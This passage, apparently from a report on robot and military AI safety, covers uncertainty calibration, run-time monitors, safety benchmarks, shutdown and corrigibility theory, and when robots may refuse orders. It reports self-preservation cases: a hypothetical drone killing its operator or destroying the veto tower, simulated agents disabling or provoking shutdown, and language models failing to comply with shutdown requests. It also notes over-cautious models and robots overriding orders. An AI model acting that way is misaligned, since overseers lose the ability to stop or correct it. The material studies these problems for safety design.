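| First-aid room | 0.48 | 0.41 | Asks | Asks |

At the first-aid room, the robot would ask whether the room belongs to the clinic. This is a good question because the order doesn't make that clear.

For a task with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest score that any of its correct steps received. The target error rate then applies to the whole task rather than to each step separately.

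The researchers tested KnowNo in simulation and on two real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, and a mobile robot in an office kitchen received orders such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there were two bowls, one of them metal. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds up the model's raw scores without calibration. The researchers adjusted it to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, then compared how often each method asked for help.

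| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food, never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

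Asking nearly doubled the success rate in the food test. KnowNo also met its target with GPT-3.5 as its language model, even though GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last options on the list. The weaker model needed help more often, in 86 percent of cases. Answering takes a person's time, though, and an officer who can answer one robot's question at every second door couldn't do that for 20 robots.

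The guarantee holds only on average over cases like the practice ones, so a robot calibrated in offices has no guarantee in a bombed hospital. It also counts all errors equally, whether the robot skips an empty cupboard or drives into the clinic's operating theatre. A target of 80 percent would be far too low for the second kind of error. A 99 percent target needs at least 99 practice cases, because with fewer the formula would require a cutoff lower than any score in the list.

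Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action and that the person answers correctly. In the kitchen trials, the robot could not always carry out the action. The plan was right in 87 percent of trials, but the robot completed only 76 percent of the tasks, so it failed to carry out about one correct plan in eight.

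### Monitors that watch the robot move

A run-time monitor is software that watches the robot while it works and intervenes if something goes wrong. For the clinic, the simplest monitor compares the robot's position with a boundary on the map and cuts in before the robot crosses it. The monitor needs a margin, because the robot takes time to stop:

**Margin = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) + position error**

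If the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, reacts after 0.3 seconds, brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared and can locate itself to within 0.3 metres, it needs a margin of 1.5 metres. This is the sum of 0.45 metres travelled before braking, 0.75 metres of braking and 0.3 metres of position error. A margin that wide could close the corridor outside the clinic and cut the robot off from the storeroom. At 0.5 metres per second, the margin is only about half a metre, so the robot can use the corridor if it slows down.

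This monitor works no matter which model controls the robot, and engineers can test it separately. Using it to enforce a fixed boundary seems safer than relying on a vision-language-action model to follow the instruction "stay out". But the monitor can't detect when the robot is blocking a stretcher.

Models that process video can monitor for such problems. *VoLo* (2026) describes a vision-language model that plans the task, monitors the action model and can interrupt it mid-movement. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's reasoning model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let it continue only once the area was clear.

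Google's figures also show how imprecise such monitors can be. When the model judged which of five 20-percent bands a task's progress fell into, it was right 57.4 percent of the time. It found the moment when something important happened with 91.3 percent accuracy, but its timing was off by an average of 0.96 seconds. If a monitor noticed the clinic door 0.96 seconds late, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel another 1.4 metres before it began to brake.

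*LEASH* (2026) tested six AI models as robot controllers and found harm rates between 9.06 and 76.92 percent in its own set of risky situations. Some models became too cautious when people were present. The paper proposes a safety layer with three gates that can work with nearly any such robot. However, the planner and all three gates share one safety policy. If that policy doesn't mention blocked doorways, none of the gates has a rule for the robot parked in front of the stretchers. A separate check with its own rules would therefore still be useful.

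### Written rules and the ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind has also tried giving robots a "constitution", a list of written rules that a model reads before it judges a situation. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) starts from examples of undesirable situations rather than abstract principles like the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. AI models propose rules that would prevent each situation, then summarise those rules. For the building search, one rule might be "don't stop in a doorway that people need".

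An automatic process then amends the rules, partly by inventing difficult variations on a situation, which tends to make the rules more general. A rule against obstructing people who need care would cover the hatch and the corridor as well as the doorway. But a more general rule leaves more for the model to interpret, which the temporal formula was meant to avoid.

The same work introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise such dangers. Later that year, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) presented ASIMOV-2.0 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They used realistic images and videos of safe situations becoming dangerous to test whether models noticed the risk, reasoned about it correctly and triggered an intervention. They also trained models to reason about the limits of a particular robot body, such as what its gripper can safely hold.

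The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, released in July 2026, is closer to the clinic problem. It tests the planning model as the supervisor of an action model. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the action model, predicts whether a task is possible and requests human help when it is uncertain. In the building, the planner should reject "drive through door 4" if door 4 leads to the clinic, determine that there is no other route to the storeroom, and request instructions from the officer.

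Hansen and Xu say that Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed safety instructions and detected people nearby better than its predecessor and other leading models. These are the developer's own results. They are evidence of progress in the planner, which is only one part of the robot.

### Why a good answer doesn't make a robot safe

A model can pass a text test by writing that the robot must not enter the clinic, and an image test by labelling the clinic door. Neither test runs the motors, so neither can show whether the robot keeps its arm out of the doorway or stops in time. As with the toy gun, a model that recognises the door in a sharp picture may miss it through dust.

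Recognising a danger doesn't reliably lead to a safe plan. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a benchmark called AgentSafe in which many AI agents perceived hazards but failed to plan and act safely. In another benchmark, SafeAgentBench, the most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10 percent of openly hazardous tasks. Newer models may do better, but tests have to examine their actions as well as their ability to notice hazards.

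Tests of the action model itself are more relevant. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video-generating model to predict what would happen if a robot carried out its chosen movements, so researchers can look for unsafe behaviour without endangering anyone. The researchers checked the approach against more than 1,600 trials of five tasks on a real two-armed robot. A generated video can still show an arm missing a glass that it would knock over in reality, and results from five tasks on a two-armed robot reveal little about how a wheeled robot would behave in a corridor.

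To test the search robot, engineers would need to build a mock clinic and run the whole system in it, with the map out of date, the sign missing, the door open and people walking past. They would need to record where the wheels and the arm went, how long the robot blocked the doorway, and whether it found the people hidden in the other rooms.

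## Making robots accept a command to stop

A robot can interpret "stop" correctly and still carry on if its software scores carrying on higher than stopping. Suppose engineers train the patrol drone in simulation and give it 10 points for each launcher it destroys, and an officer vetoes three of every ten attacks. Over ten launchers, a drone that obeys scores 70 points, while one that ignores the officer scores 100. If the engineers subtract 5 points for each ignored veto, the disobedient drone still scores 85. Obedience scores higher only if the penalty is more than 10 points for each ignored veto.

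Being shut down also loses the drone points, because it can't destroy launchers without power. The software can therefore score higher by avoiding shutdown, even without a fear of death or a wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes this point with a line from co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

### A drone story that turned out to be hypothetical

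In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* (2023), he said that the drone killed its operator after the operator vetoed some attacks. He said that when the trainers subtracted points for this, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the vetoes.

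None of this happened, even in a simulation, so the story is not evidence of how real drones behave. After it went viral, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. Demarest (2023) reports in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* that an Air Force spokesperson also said no such test took place.

It does illustrate a mistake designers could make. A penalty for killing the operator would not protect the tower, and adding one for destroying the tower would leave other ways to avoid a veto. The War Zone asked why the imagined designers had merely subtracted points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. If a separate device had blocked every shot the operator had not approved, the drone could not have fired at the operator or the tower.

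Rewarding a robot for stopping can also lead it to provoke stop commands. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a simulated robot that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables these requests. With no special rule, the best-scoring robot goes straight to its target and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button, and if they reward shutdown, it goes back over the tile to trigger a request. Similarly, a patrol drone with a large enough reward for obeying "hold fire" might aim at buses so that the officer would order it to stop.

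Some language models have failed to comply with shutdown requests in tests, including tests reported in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). This does not show that fielded weapons fail to comply with such requests.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, the robot tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which may be positive or negative. It has three choices:

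- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, meaning that it proposes the action and waits while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

A perfectly informed, rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The result is U in the first case and 0 in the second, so it is always the larger of the two:

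**Value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)]**

Since max(U, 0) is never less than either U or 0, deferring is on average at least as good as either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

Suppose the drone proposes to attack a launcher. The attack is worth +10 to the officer if the road is clear and −20 if the school bus is nearby. The drone's software gives the clear road a probability of 0.6 and the bus 0.4:

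- **Acting:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- **Switching off:** 0
- **Deferring:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The drone gains 6 by leaving the officer in control, because the officer's choice reveals whether the bus is there. A switch triggered at random, for example by lightning, would reveal nothing. If such a switch stopped half of the attacks, waiting for it would be worth half of −2, or −1, so the drone would do better to switch itself off.

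### When the person makes mistakes

Real officers are neither perfectly informed nor always rational. Suppose this one makes the wrong choice 20 percent of the time, whether the road is clear or not. The drone then carries out only 80 percent of the good attacks and also 20 percent of the bad ones:

**Value of deferring = 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2**

This is still better than acting or switching off. But if the software gives the clear road a probability of 0.95, acting becomes the best choice:

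| Probability of a clear road | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect officer | Defer to an officer who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

With this officer, the drone scores better by acting alone whenever it is more than about 89 percent sure that the road is clear. If it were 95 percent sure, it would defer only to an officer who was wrong less than about 9.5 percent of the time.

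A robot is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let its only passenger, a toddler on the way to preschool, switch it off. But the argument for bypassing the officer depends on the drone's 95 percent estimate being accurate. If the drone were as overconfident as the program that Major General Simpson described, and put the chance of a clear road at 90 percent when it was really 25 percent, it would calculate a value of 7 for attacking and 6.8 for deferring, so it would attack. The true average value of that attack would be −12.5.

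For beliefs about U that follow a bell curve, the researchers derive a general formula for how much the robot gains by deferring instead of taking its next best option:

**Gain from deferring = σ² × R − |μ| × C**

The variance σ² measures the robot's uncertainty about U, and μ is the value the robot expects. R measures how much more likely the person is to allow the action as its true value rises, and C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worth more when the robot is more uncertain and the person is more reliable, and worth less when the person is likely to overrule a choice that the robot expects to matter greatly.

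Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a drone that was uncertain about everything would send the officer every decision, including easy ones. In the researchers' simulations, the robot's usefulness fell when it was more uncertain than the evidence justified, and fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between too much certainty and too little. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that designers should avoid machine learning models that ignore uncertainty, because when the person is not fully rational, a robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

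The result also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A drone that could find out about the bus another way might disable the switch, look for itself and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses this weakness. Better sensors could make it worse, because the drone would have less to learn from the officer.

More fundamentally, Hudson points out that the robot must already be trying to maximise what the person values, and nobody knows how to ensure that. The drone that earns 10 points per launcher has no such goal. No matter how uncertain it is about the bus, the officer's veto gives it no information about how to earn more points.

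### Learning that ignores interruptions

Robots that learn by trial and error can also learn to avoid stop commands if people interrupt them during training. Suppose the drone can patrol a northern or a southern road. The northern road earns 10 points if the drone completes the flight and nothing if the officer turns it back, which happens half the time. The southern road always earns 7. A learning method that averages the results will value the northern road at 5 and send the drone south, where nobody interrupts it.

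In 2016 Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University proposed "safe interruptibility" to prevent this. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a post by the American AI safety research organisation MIRI, explains that a learning robot might otherwise learn to disable its red button. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a common method, is already safely interruptible. When Q-learning updates the value of a step, it uses the best action available afterwards, even if the robot was made to take a different one. The northern road therefore keeps its value of 10. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually took, but the researchers showed that engineers can easily modify it to be safely interruptible.

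This keeps interruptions from distorting what the robot learns, but the robot also learns nothing useful from them. If the officer turned the drone back because villagers walk along the northern road, the drone will keep choosing that road and the officer will have to keep stopping it. In the off-switch game, the robot instead treats a stop command as evidence that its plan was bad.

*The Veto Variable* notes that the proof covers particular learning methods and what they learn in the long run. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee how a drone will behave after limited training. Hudson adds that the approach needs a model of the world that leaves out the robot itself and the stop signals. Software that can include its own radio link in its plans could still calculate that it would destroy more launchers without the link. Swarms are harder still, because each drone also learns from other drones'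 behaviour, which someone may have interrupted.

### Thornley's theorem and his proposal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley listed three requirements for a good solution. The system should shut down when someone presses a button, should not prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proved that a system that meets some seemingly ordinary conditions will usually fail the second requirement.

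Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains the theorem with three choices. The system can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Each choice changes the probability of shutdown. In the following example, with invented figures, staying on is worth 10:

| Choice | Probability of shutdown | Average value if shutdown is worth 4 | Average value if shutdown is worth 12 |
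|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the pressing | 10% | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Leave the button alone | 30% | 8.2 | 10.6 |
| Cause the pressing | 60% | 6.4 | 11.2 |

A system always does best by preventing its own shutdown if shutdown is worth less to it than staying on, and by causing shutdown if it is worth more. It has no reason to interfere only if the two are worth exactly the same. The right penalty or reward is therefore hard to find, because even a small error gives the system a reason to interfere with the button.

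The proof makes six assumptions. Most of them require the system's choices to be consistent. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C. The most debatable assumption is that the system cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. A designer could try to train the system to avoid interfering for its own sake, but Thornley argues that this would be difficult.

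Thornley proposes instead that the system should have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. A drone designed this way would prefer a half-hour patrol that finds two launchers to a half-hour patrol that finds one. But it would have no preference between any half-hour patrol and any two-hour patrol, so it would have no reason to spend effort avoiding an early shutdown.

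Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues, a team that includes Thornley, trained simulated agents to behave like this. The agents moved around a grid, collected coins and could press buttons that made the game longer. The training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible at each game length and for choosing each length equally often. They scored close to the maximum on both measures.

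Thorstad objects that this makes the agents less useful. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game two. An ordinary agent lengthens the game and collects two, while a neutral agent lengthens it half the time and collects 1.5 on average. If the long game offers 100 coins, the neutral agent still chooses it only half the time and averages 50.5. A search robot trained this way might use up its battery early on half of its missions, even though driving more slowly would have given it time to find more people. The patrol drone would lose less of its usefulness if the commander set the length of the flight and the drone couldn't change it.

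According to Hudson, the proposal also doesn't fully ensure that the system accepts a stop command. The system plans for each length as if it were certain to occur, so even a tiny chance of continuing after a stop command can influence its plans as much as a certainty would.

### Putting the stop command first

Another approach ranks obedience above the mission, so that destroying any number of launchers can't make up for ignoring a stop command. The software compares two plans by obedience first and considers the mission only if they tie. With ordinary weights, a large enough gain for the mission always outweighs disobedience. If ignoring a command loses 1,000 points and destroying a launcher earns 10, for example, ignoring the command scores higher when it lets the robot destroy 101 launchers.

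*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five goals from highest to lowest priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects on the world, and doing the task, for which the reward is capped. The paper proves that a system with these goals is exactly corrigible in a single round of a version of the off-switch game, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown by its authorised operators. For longer operation, it proves that the probability of a violation stays below a limit if the system has learned to measure each goal accurately enough and plans well enough. A learned measure of "deference" may be much less accurate in a battle than in training, which would weaken the guarantee.

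Small probabilities create another problem for any strict ranking. Flying behind a hill might raise the probability that the drone misses a stop command by one in a million. Under a strict ranking, that difference outweighs the whole mission, and the drone might never take off. Designers can tell the software to treat tiny differences as ties, but someone must then decide how large a risk of disobedience to accept.

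*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out a similar ranking mathematically. ("Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of a lower-ranked good is worth as much as even a little of a higher-ranked one.) In its model, the robot can block or cause its own shutdown, and blocking must always be a worse choice when a person has requested shutdown.

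A robot can also decide to obey a stop command without ending the danger. *Human Control* (2023) therefore treats the decision to obey and the shutdown as separate events, and counts a system as shut down only if any subagents it controls have shut down too. For example, the lead drone of a swarm could accept "stop" and land while eight others continue the attack it assigned to them, leaving the people on the road in danger.

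### Rewarding a robot as if it had refused

Hudson's own proposal changes the robot's goal so that accepting a stop command, or any other authorised update, costs it nothing. It works in three steps:

1. The robot gets a free option to refuse commands. This makes it pointless to spend time or effort on preventing them.
2. The software scores each action by how well the original mission would probably go if the robot refused all commands, even if the robot actually accepts them. The robot receives this score when it chooses the action, so a later interruption can't reduce it.
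3. The robot gets a small bonus for accepting commands.

Suppose the patrol drone can fly directly to its search area or make a detour behind a ridge, where stop commands can't reach it. With invented scores and a bonus of 0.1, the change has this effect:

| Action | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse commands | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept commands | 6 | 10.1 |
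| Detour, refuse commands | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept commands | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original scores, the drone flies directly and refuses commands. If its designers only removed the option to refuse, it would make the detour, because the detour scores 9 and flying directly while accepting commands scores 6. Under the new scores, it flies directly and accepts commands.

Hudson proves that the change works for nearly any goal, provided the goal doesn't treat the robot's survival as an end in itself. Under some conditions, the robot performs as well as it would have with the original goal until the first command arrives. In simple grid tests, robots with standard training avoided shutdown, while those trained with the new goal accepted it. Hudson also reports that language models behaved better when their written instructions included the method.

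This looks like the most complete of the proposals, because it deals with both avoiding and provoking a stop command without making the robot choose its lifespan at random. But a grid is far simpler than the conditions an armed drone would face. The method also needs accurate predictions. If the software overrated the detour by more than one point, the drone would fly behind the ridge. If the detour took no extra time, the two routes would tie and the scoring would not discourage the detour. Hudson therefore says that disrupting the command system must always lower the robot's score. An army might also hesitate to buy a weapon with a built-in option to refuse orders, even if the scoring doesn't favor using it.

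### The 2026 reassessment

Thorstad argued in June 2026 that the case for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown is weaker than many researchers believe. He addresses the claim that an AI system could cause human extinction because nobody would be able to turn it off. He makes three main criticisms.

A system may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for people's wishes, may favour shutdown. So it won't necessarily try to survive just because survival helps with one goal.

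Thorstad also argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out the effect of being asked to shut down. A request can change a machine's choice because it is evidence that something terrible may happen if the machine keeps running, and because the machine may value doing what people ask. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he finds on a walk but drops it when asked.

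Finally, Thorstad rejects an assumption behind a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that a system is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, however strangely that goal would make it behave in new situations. He replies that modern systems generalise better than this. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. It objects that what a system would do under most rearrangements of its values is little guide to what it will do with the values it has.

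These are good reasons not to treat shutdown avoidance as inevitable. But a weapon can do terrible harm without coming close to causing human extinction, so the threshold for worrying should be much lower. Thorstad's argument about requests also helps only if the machine has learned to respond to what people want. A drone scored only on launchers has no reason to treat "hold fire" as a warning or to value obedience. His criticisms are therefore more reassuring about a system broadly trained on human preferences than about a weapon with a narrow score.

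### A cut-off that the software can't control

Engineers can avoid much of this uncertainty by making the stop command independent of the software that pursues the mission. A relay (an electrically operated switch) can disconnect the drone's firing circuit. If the relay has its own receiver and battery, and no wire lets the mission computer close it, the drone can't fire once someone opens it, however highly its software scores firing. The relay should also need power to stay closed, so that a broken wire or an empty battery disarms the drone.

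A relay that disarms the drone is much easier to test than a learned goal. Engineers can open the relay thousands of times, in heat, cold and vibration, and count the failures. If a relay sticks closed once in 1,000 attempts, two relays in series will both stick once in a million attempts if their failures are independent. The second relay roughly doubles the chance that a fault disarms the drone by mistake, but that is usually a safe way for a weapon to fail.

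If the relay stays closed only while it receives regular permission, destroying the communication tower disarms the drone, so a drone that scores points for attacks would score higher by leaving the tower intact. If the relay instead opened only on receiving a stop signal, the drone would stay armed after destroying the tower, as in Hamilton's story.

The cut-off can't recall a missile that has already left the drone, and it is useless if nobody activates it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a Massachusetts railway station in February 2026, when an escalator trapped a man at the bottom and tightened his shirt around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An officer who has to notice a bus on a small screen has a harder task than those riders, who could see the danger and were allowed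 to press the button.

Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that the system was not stopped in about 80 percent of them. In cases of physical harm where a stop would have been possible but did not happen, the system usually lacked the technical capacity to be stopped. The percentages are rough because two language models classified the incidents, but they suggest that many AI systems capable of physical harm still lack a basic means of being stopped.

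### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Cutting all the power is a reasonable way to stop an escalator, though a sudden halt can injure riders. It usually stops a wheeled robot safely too, if the brakes engage without power. But if the robot's arm is holding a beam off a trapped person, cutting the power may make it drop the beam.

A drone needs power to steer and usually to stay in the air. If a drone with rotors loses power at a height of 120 metres, it falls for about 5 seconds and hits the ground at around 175 kilometres an hour, ignoring air resistance. If it was travelling at 15 metres per second, it lands roughly 75 metres further on, possibly in a street. A winged drone may glide for several kilometres with nobody steering it. Either drone may still be carrying missiles.

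The War Zone mentioned separate ways to shut off a drone's weapons, propulsion or sensors. They have very different effects on people below:

| What the cut-off disables | What it prevents | Remaining danger to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| The firing circuit | Any further launch | Missiles already in flight, or a later crash |
| The targeting sensors | The search for new targets | An attack on a position already in memory, if the weapons still work |
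| The engine | Continued powered flight | The falling drone and its explosives |
| All power | Any further action by the drone | The same fall, with no chance to steer |

Perez distinguishes simple stops, such as the escalator's, from sequenced ones. Chemical plants and armed drones both have to shut down in sequence. The officer's command should first disconnect the drone's firing circuit, which is safe to do at any height. The drone should then stop searching for targets but keep the sensors and computer it needs for flying, travel to a landing place away from people, and switch off its motor on the ground. The flight computer should be separate from the mission software so that the software that caused the problem doesn't also control the flight to the landing place.

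The European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to military systems, requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". As Perez notes, such rules rarely specify what counts as safe. For a drone flying over a town, an engineer has to decide this before take-off by choosing an empty field where it will land and a second one in case it can't reach the first.

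## When a robot should refuse an order

A reliable stop command lets an officer prevent a drone from attacking a school bus, but it doesn't help if the officer orders the attack. In that case, the children's safety depends on justified refusal, in which the drone deliberately disobeys and gives a reason that an authorised person can review. If the drone doesn't fire because its missile rack is jammed, that is a malfunction rather than a refusal.

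### What a soldier must refuse

A soldier who received the same order would have to refuse it. The ICRC teaches soldiers that a superior's order is no defence to a war crime if they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, the circumstances that made the order unlawful. It acknowledges that refusing is much easier said than done, because armed forces depend on obedience. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders* (Sergio, 2026) also links the efficiency of armed forces to superiors' power to give orders and subordinates' duty to carry them out.

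Military law commonly requires soldiers to refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary sense would recognise it as a crime. An order to fire on a school bus clearly qualifies. An order to attack a launcher near three farmhouses may not, because its lawfulness depends on the attack's military advantage, which a private usually can't judge.

This test is difficult to apply to a machine, which has no ordinary sense. A machine also bears no legal responsibility, so the threat of punishment cannot make it refuse. It will refuse only if its designers built it to. A machine built this way can reproduce the practical effect of the soldier's duty, which is to stop a criminal order.

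Arkin and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". They note that at the Nuremberg trials, for orders to excuse a soldier, he also had to have believed that the act was permissible and that it was the only morally reasonable choice. They argue that people can check whether a robot met these conditions by inspecting the facts and rules in its memory, and that responsibility then returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it. This could help an investigator, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself, because a robot whose database listed a school as a barracks would satisfy both conditions and still kill the pupils.

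### The house with children inside

In their 2008 study for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin and colleagues describe a commander who orders a robot to attack a house known to shelter insurgents. The robot's sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside. It refuses the order because its instructions require it to minimise civilian casualties. They ask whether the robot or the commander should prevail. The robot may have the better view, but the order is legitimate as far as the commander knows. They also ask who would be responsible for what happens next, and leave both questions open.

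The robot and the officer may have different information. If the robot sends its sensor images with its refusal, the officer may cancel the attack, or may recognise the "children" as goats. Holding fire is a sensible default while they sort this out, unless the insurgents are shooting at soldiers from the windows and people are dying with every minute of delay. If the insurgents escape and attack a market the next day, the robot can't be held responsible. Commanders who approve a refusal rule therefore have to accept beforehand that some enemies will escape because of it.

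Lin and colleagues also worry that allowing robots to refuse orders could widen the circumstances in which human soldiers may refuse them. This would be harmful if soldiers began to reject lawful orders they disliked, but useful if a robot's images gave them good grounds to question an attack.

### Five checks on a directive

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, developed a way for a robot to decide whether to accept an order and to explain a refusal. They list five conditions. Applied to the robot that searches the damaged building, they might lead to these refusals:

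| Check | What the software must establish | Possible reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether the robot knows how to do the task | It has no program for opening this kind of door |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to do it | Its arm is broken |
| Priority and timing | Whether it can do it right now | It is still holding up a beam |
| Role and obligation | Whether its relationship to the speaker obliges it to obey | The speaker is a passer-by |
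| Permissibility | Whether the task would break a rule | The route leads through the clinic |

Most earlier robots could give only the reasons for refusing at the top of this table, such as not knowing how to do the task. Briggs and Scheutz wanted one system to handle all the reasons. For authority, they distinguish a supervisor, who can set ordinary goals, from an administrator, who can also set reserved ones. On the patrol drone, a junior officer could be allowed to shorten a flight, while only a senior officer could extend it.

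The software combines the last two checks in one rule:

**Adopt the goal if the robot is obliged to pursue it AND no rule permits the robot not to.**

The demonstration used one rule of permission, which let a robot refuse any order that could harm anyone, including itself. A person told Nao, a small humanoid robot, to sit down and stand up, and it did. Then the person told it to walk forward while it was standing at the edge of a table. The robot's sonar detected no surface ahead, so the action failed, and the robot gave the missing surface as the reason. When the person repeated the order, the robot had already stored that fact, and it objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person promised to catch it. The software treated the promise as an exception to its rule about edges, and the robot walked forward at the next order.

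The order was the same each time, and only the robot's information changed. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that refusing here reverses the ranking of two of Asimov's laws, which put obedience above a robot's survival.

The weakness is that the published rules don't check whether the person can catch the robot or intends to. If the promise is false, a small robot might fall off a table and break. If an officer told an armed robot that the children had left the house, the same rules could allow the attack. The robot should check such a claim against its own sensor data and keep refusing as long as it detects children. Briggs and Scheutz present their work as a proof of concept. They wrote some of the explanations by hand and left systematic tests with people for later.

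A robot also has options short of refusing an order. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* describes a model for robot guides in which the robot may propose another plan or ask for clarification, and overrides the person only if necessary. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) gives a military example in which a commander tells an unmanned ground vehicle to report back if its risk of detection rises or a detour adds more than 5 percent to the travel time, which would be two minutes on a 40-minute journey. The vehicle then repeats the mission and its main limits to the commander. Exchanges like these could reveal many conflicts before the robot had to refuse an order.

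### What obedience costs when people make mistakes

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what a robot gives up by always obeying. The off-switch game asks when a robot should let a person stop it. In this model the person orders a particular action each time, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The person knows what he or she wants but sometimes orders the wrong thing:

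**The chance of an order is proportional to exp(value of the action ÷ β)**

A larger β means a more error-prone person. Most of the simulations used a β of 2. At that value, a person choosing between two actions would order the better one 73 percent of the time if it was worth 2 points more, and 99.3 percent of the time if it was worth 10 points more. Serious mistakes are therefore rare in the model, but they may be more common for an officer who can't see the children in the house.

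A robot can estimate what a person wants from many past orders, so that occasional mistakes largely cancel out. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model is correct, acting on the best such estimate is on average at least as good as obeying, and better unless the person always gives the best order. In simulations with ten possible actions, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. When the person was more error-prone, the robot took longer to learn what they wanted but eventually gained more from disobeying.

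A robot may refuse orders it should follow if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the patrol drone compares routes only by time and fuel, and an officer orders a longer route because it avoids a village. If the designers assumed that officers always prefer to save time and fuel, no preference in the model can explain the order. The drone would treat it as a mistake and fly over the village. In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than fully obedient ones. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features were more obedient, and still did better than if they had always obeyed.

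Milli and colleagues propose a test for this fault. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever they are. For each order, it infers the person's preferences from that order alone and checks whether those preferences would lead it to choose the ordered action. If they often would not, its model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, the test helped robots whose models were missing features and did not make robots with complete models perform worse. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

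That advice is good for an order to avoid a village but bad for an order to attack one, because the model assumes that the robot's goal should be whatever the person wants. If an officer wanted to kill villagers, a robot that learned his preferences from his orders would get better at killing them. Inferring preferences can correct mistakes in a well-meaning officer's orders, but refusing a criminal order requires a rule that doesn't depend on what the officer wants.

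### Reasons that a person can review

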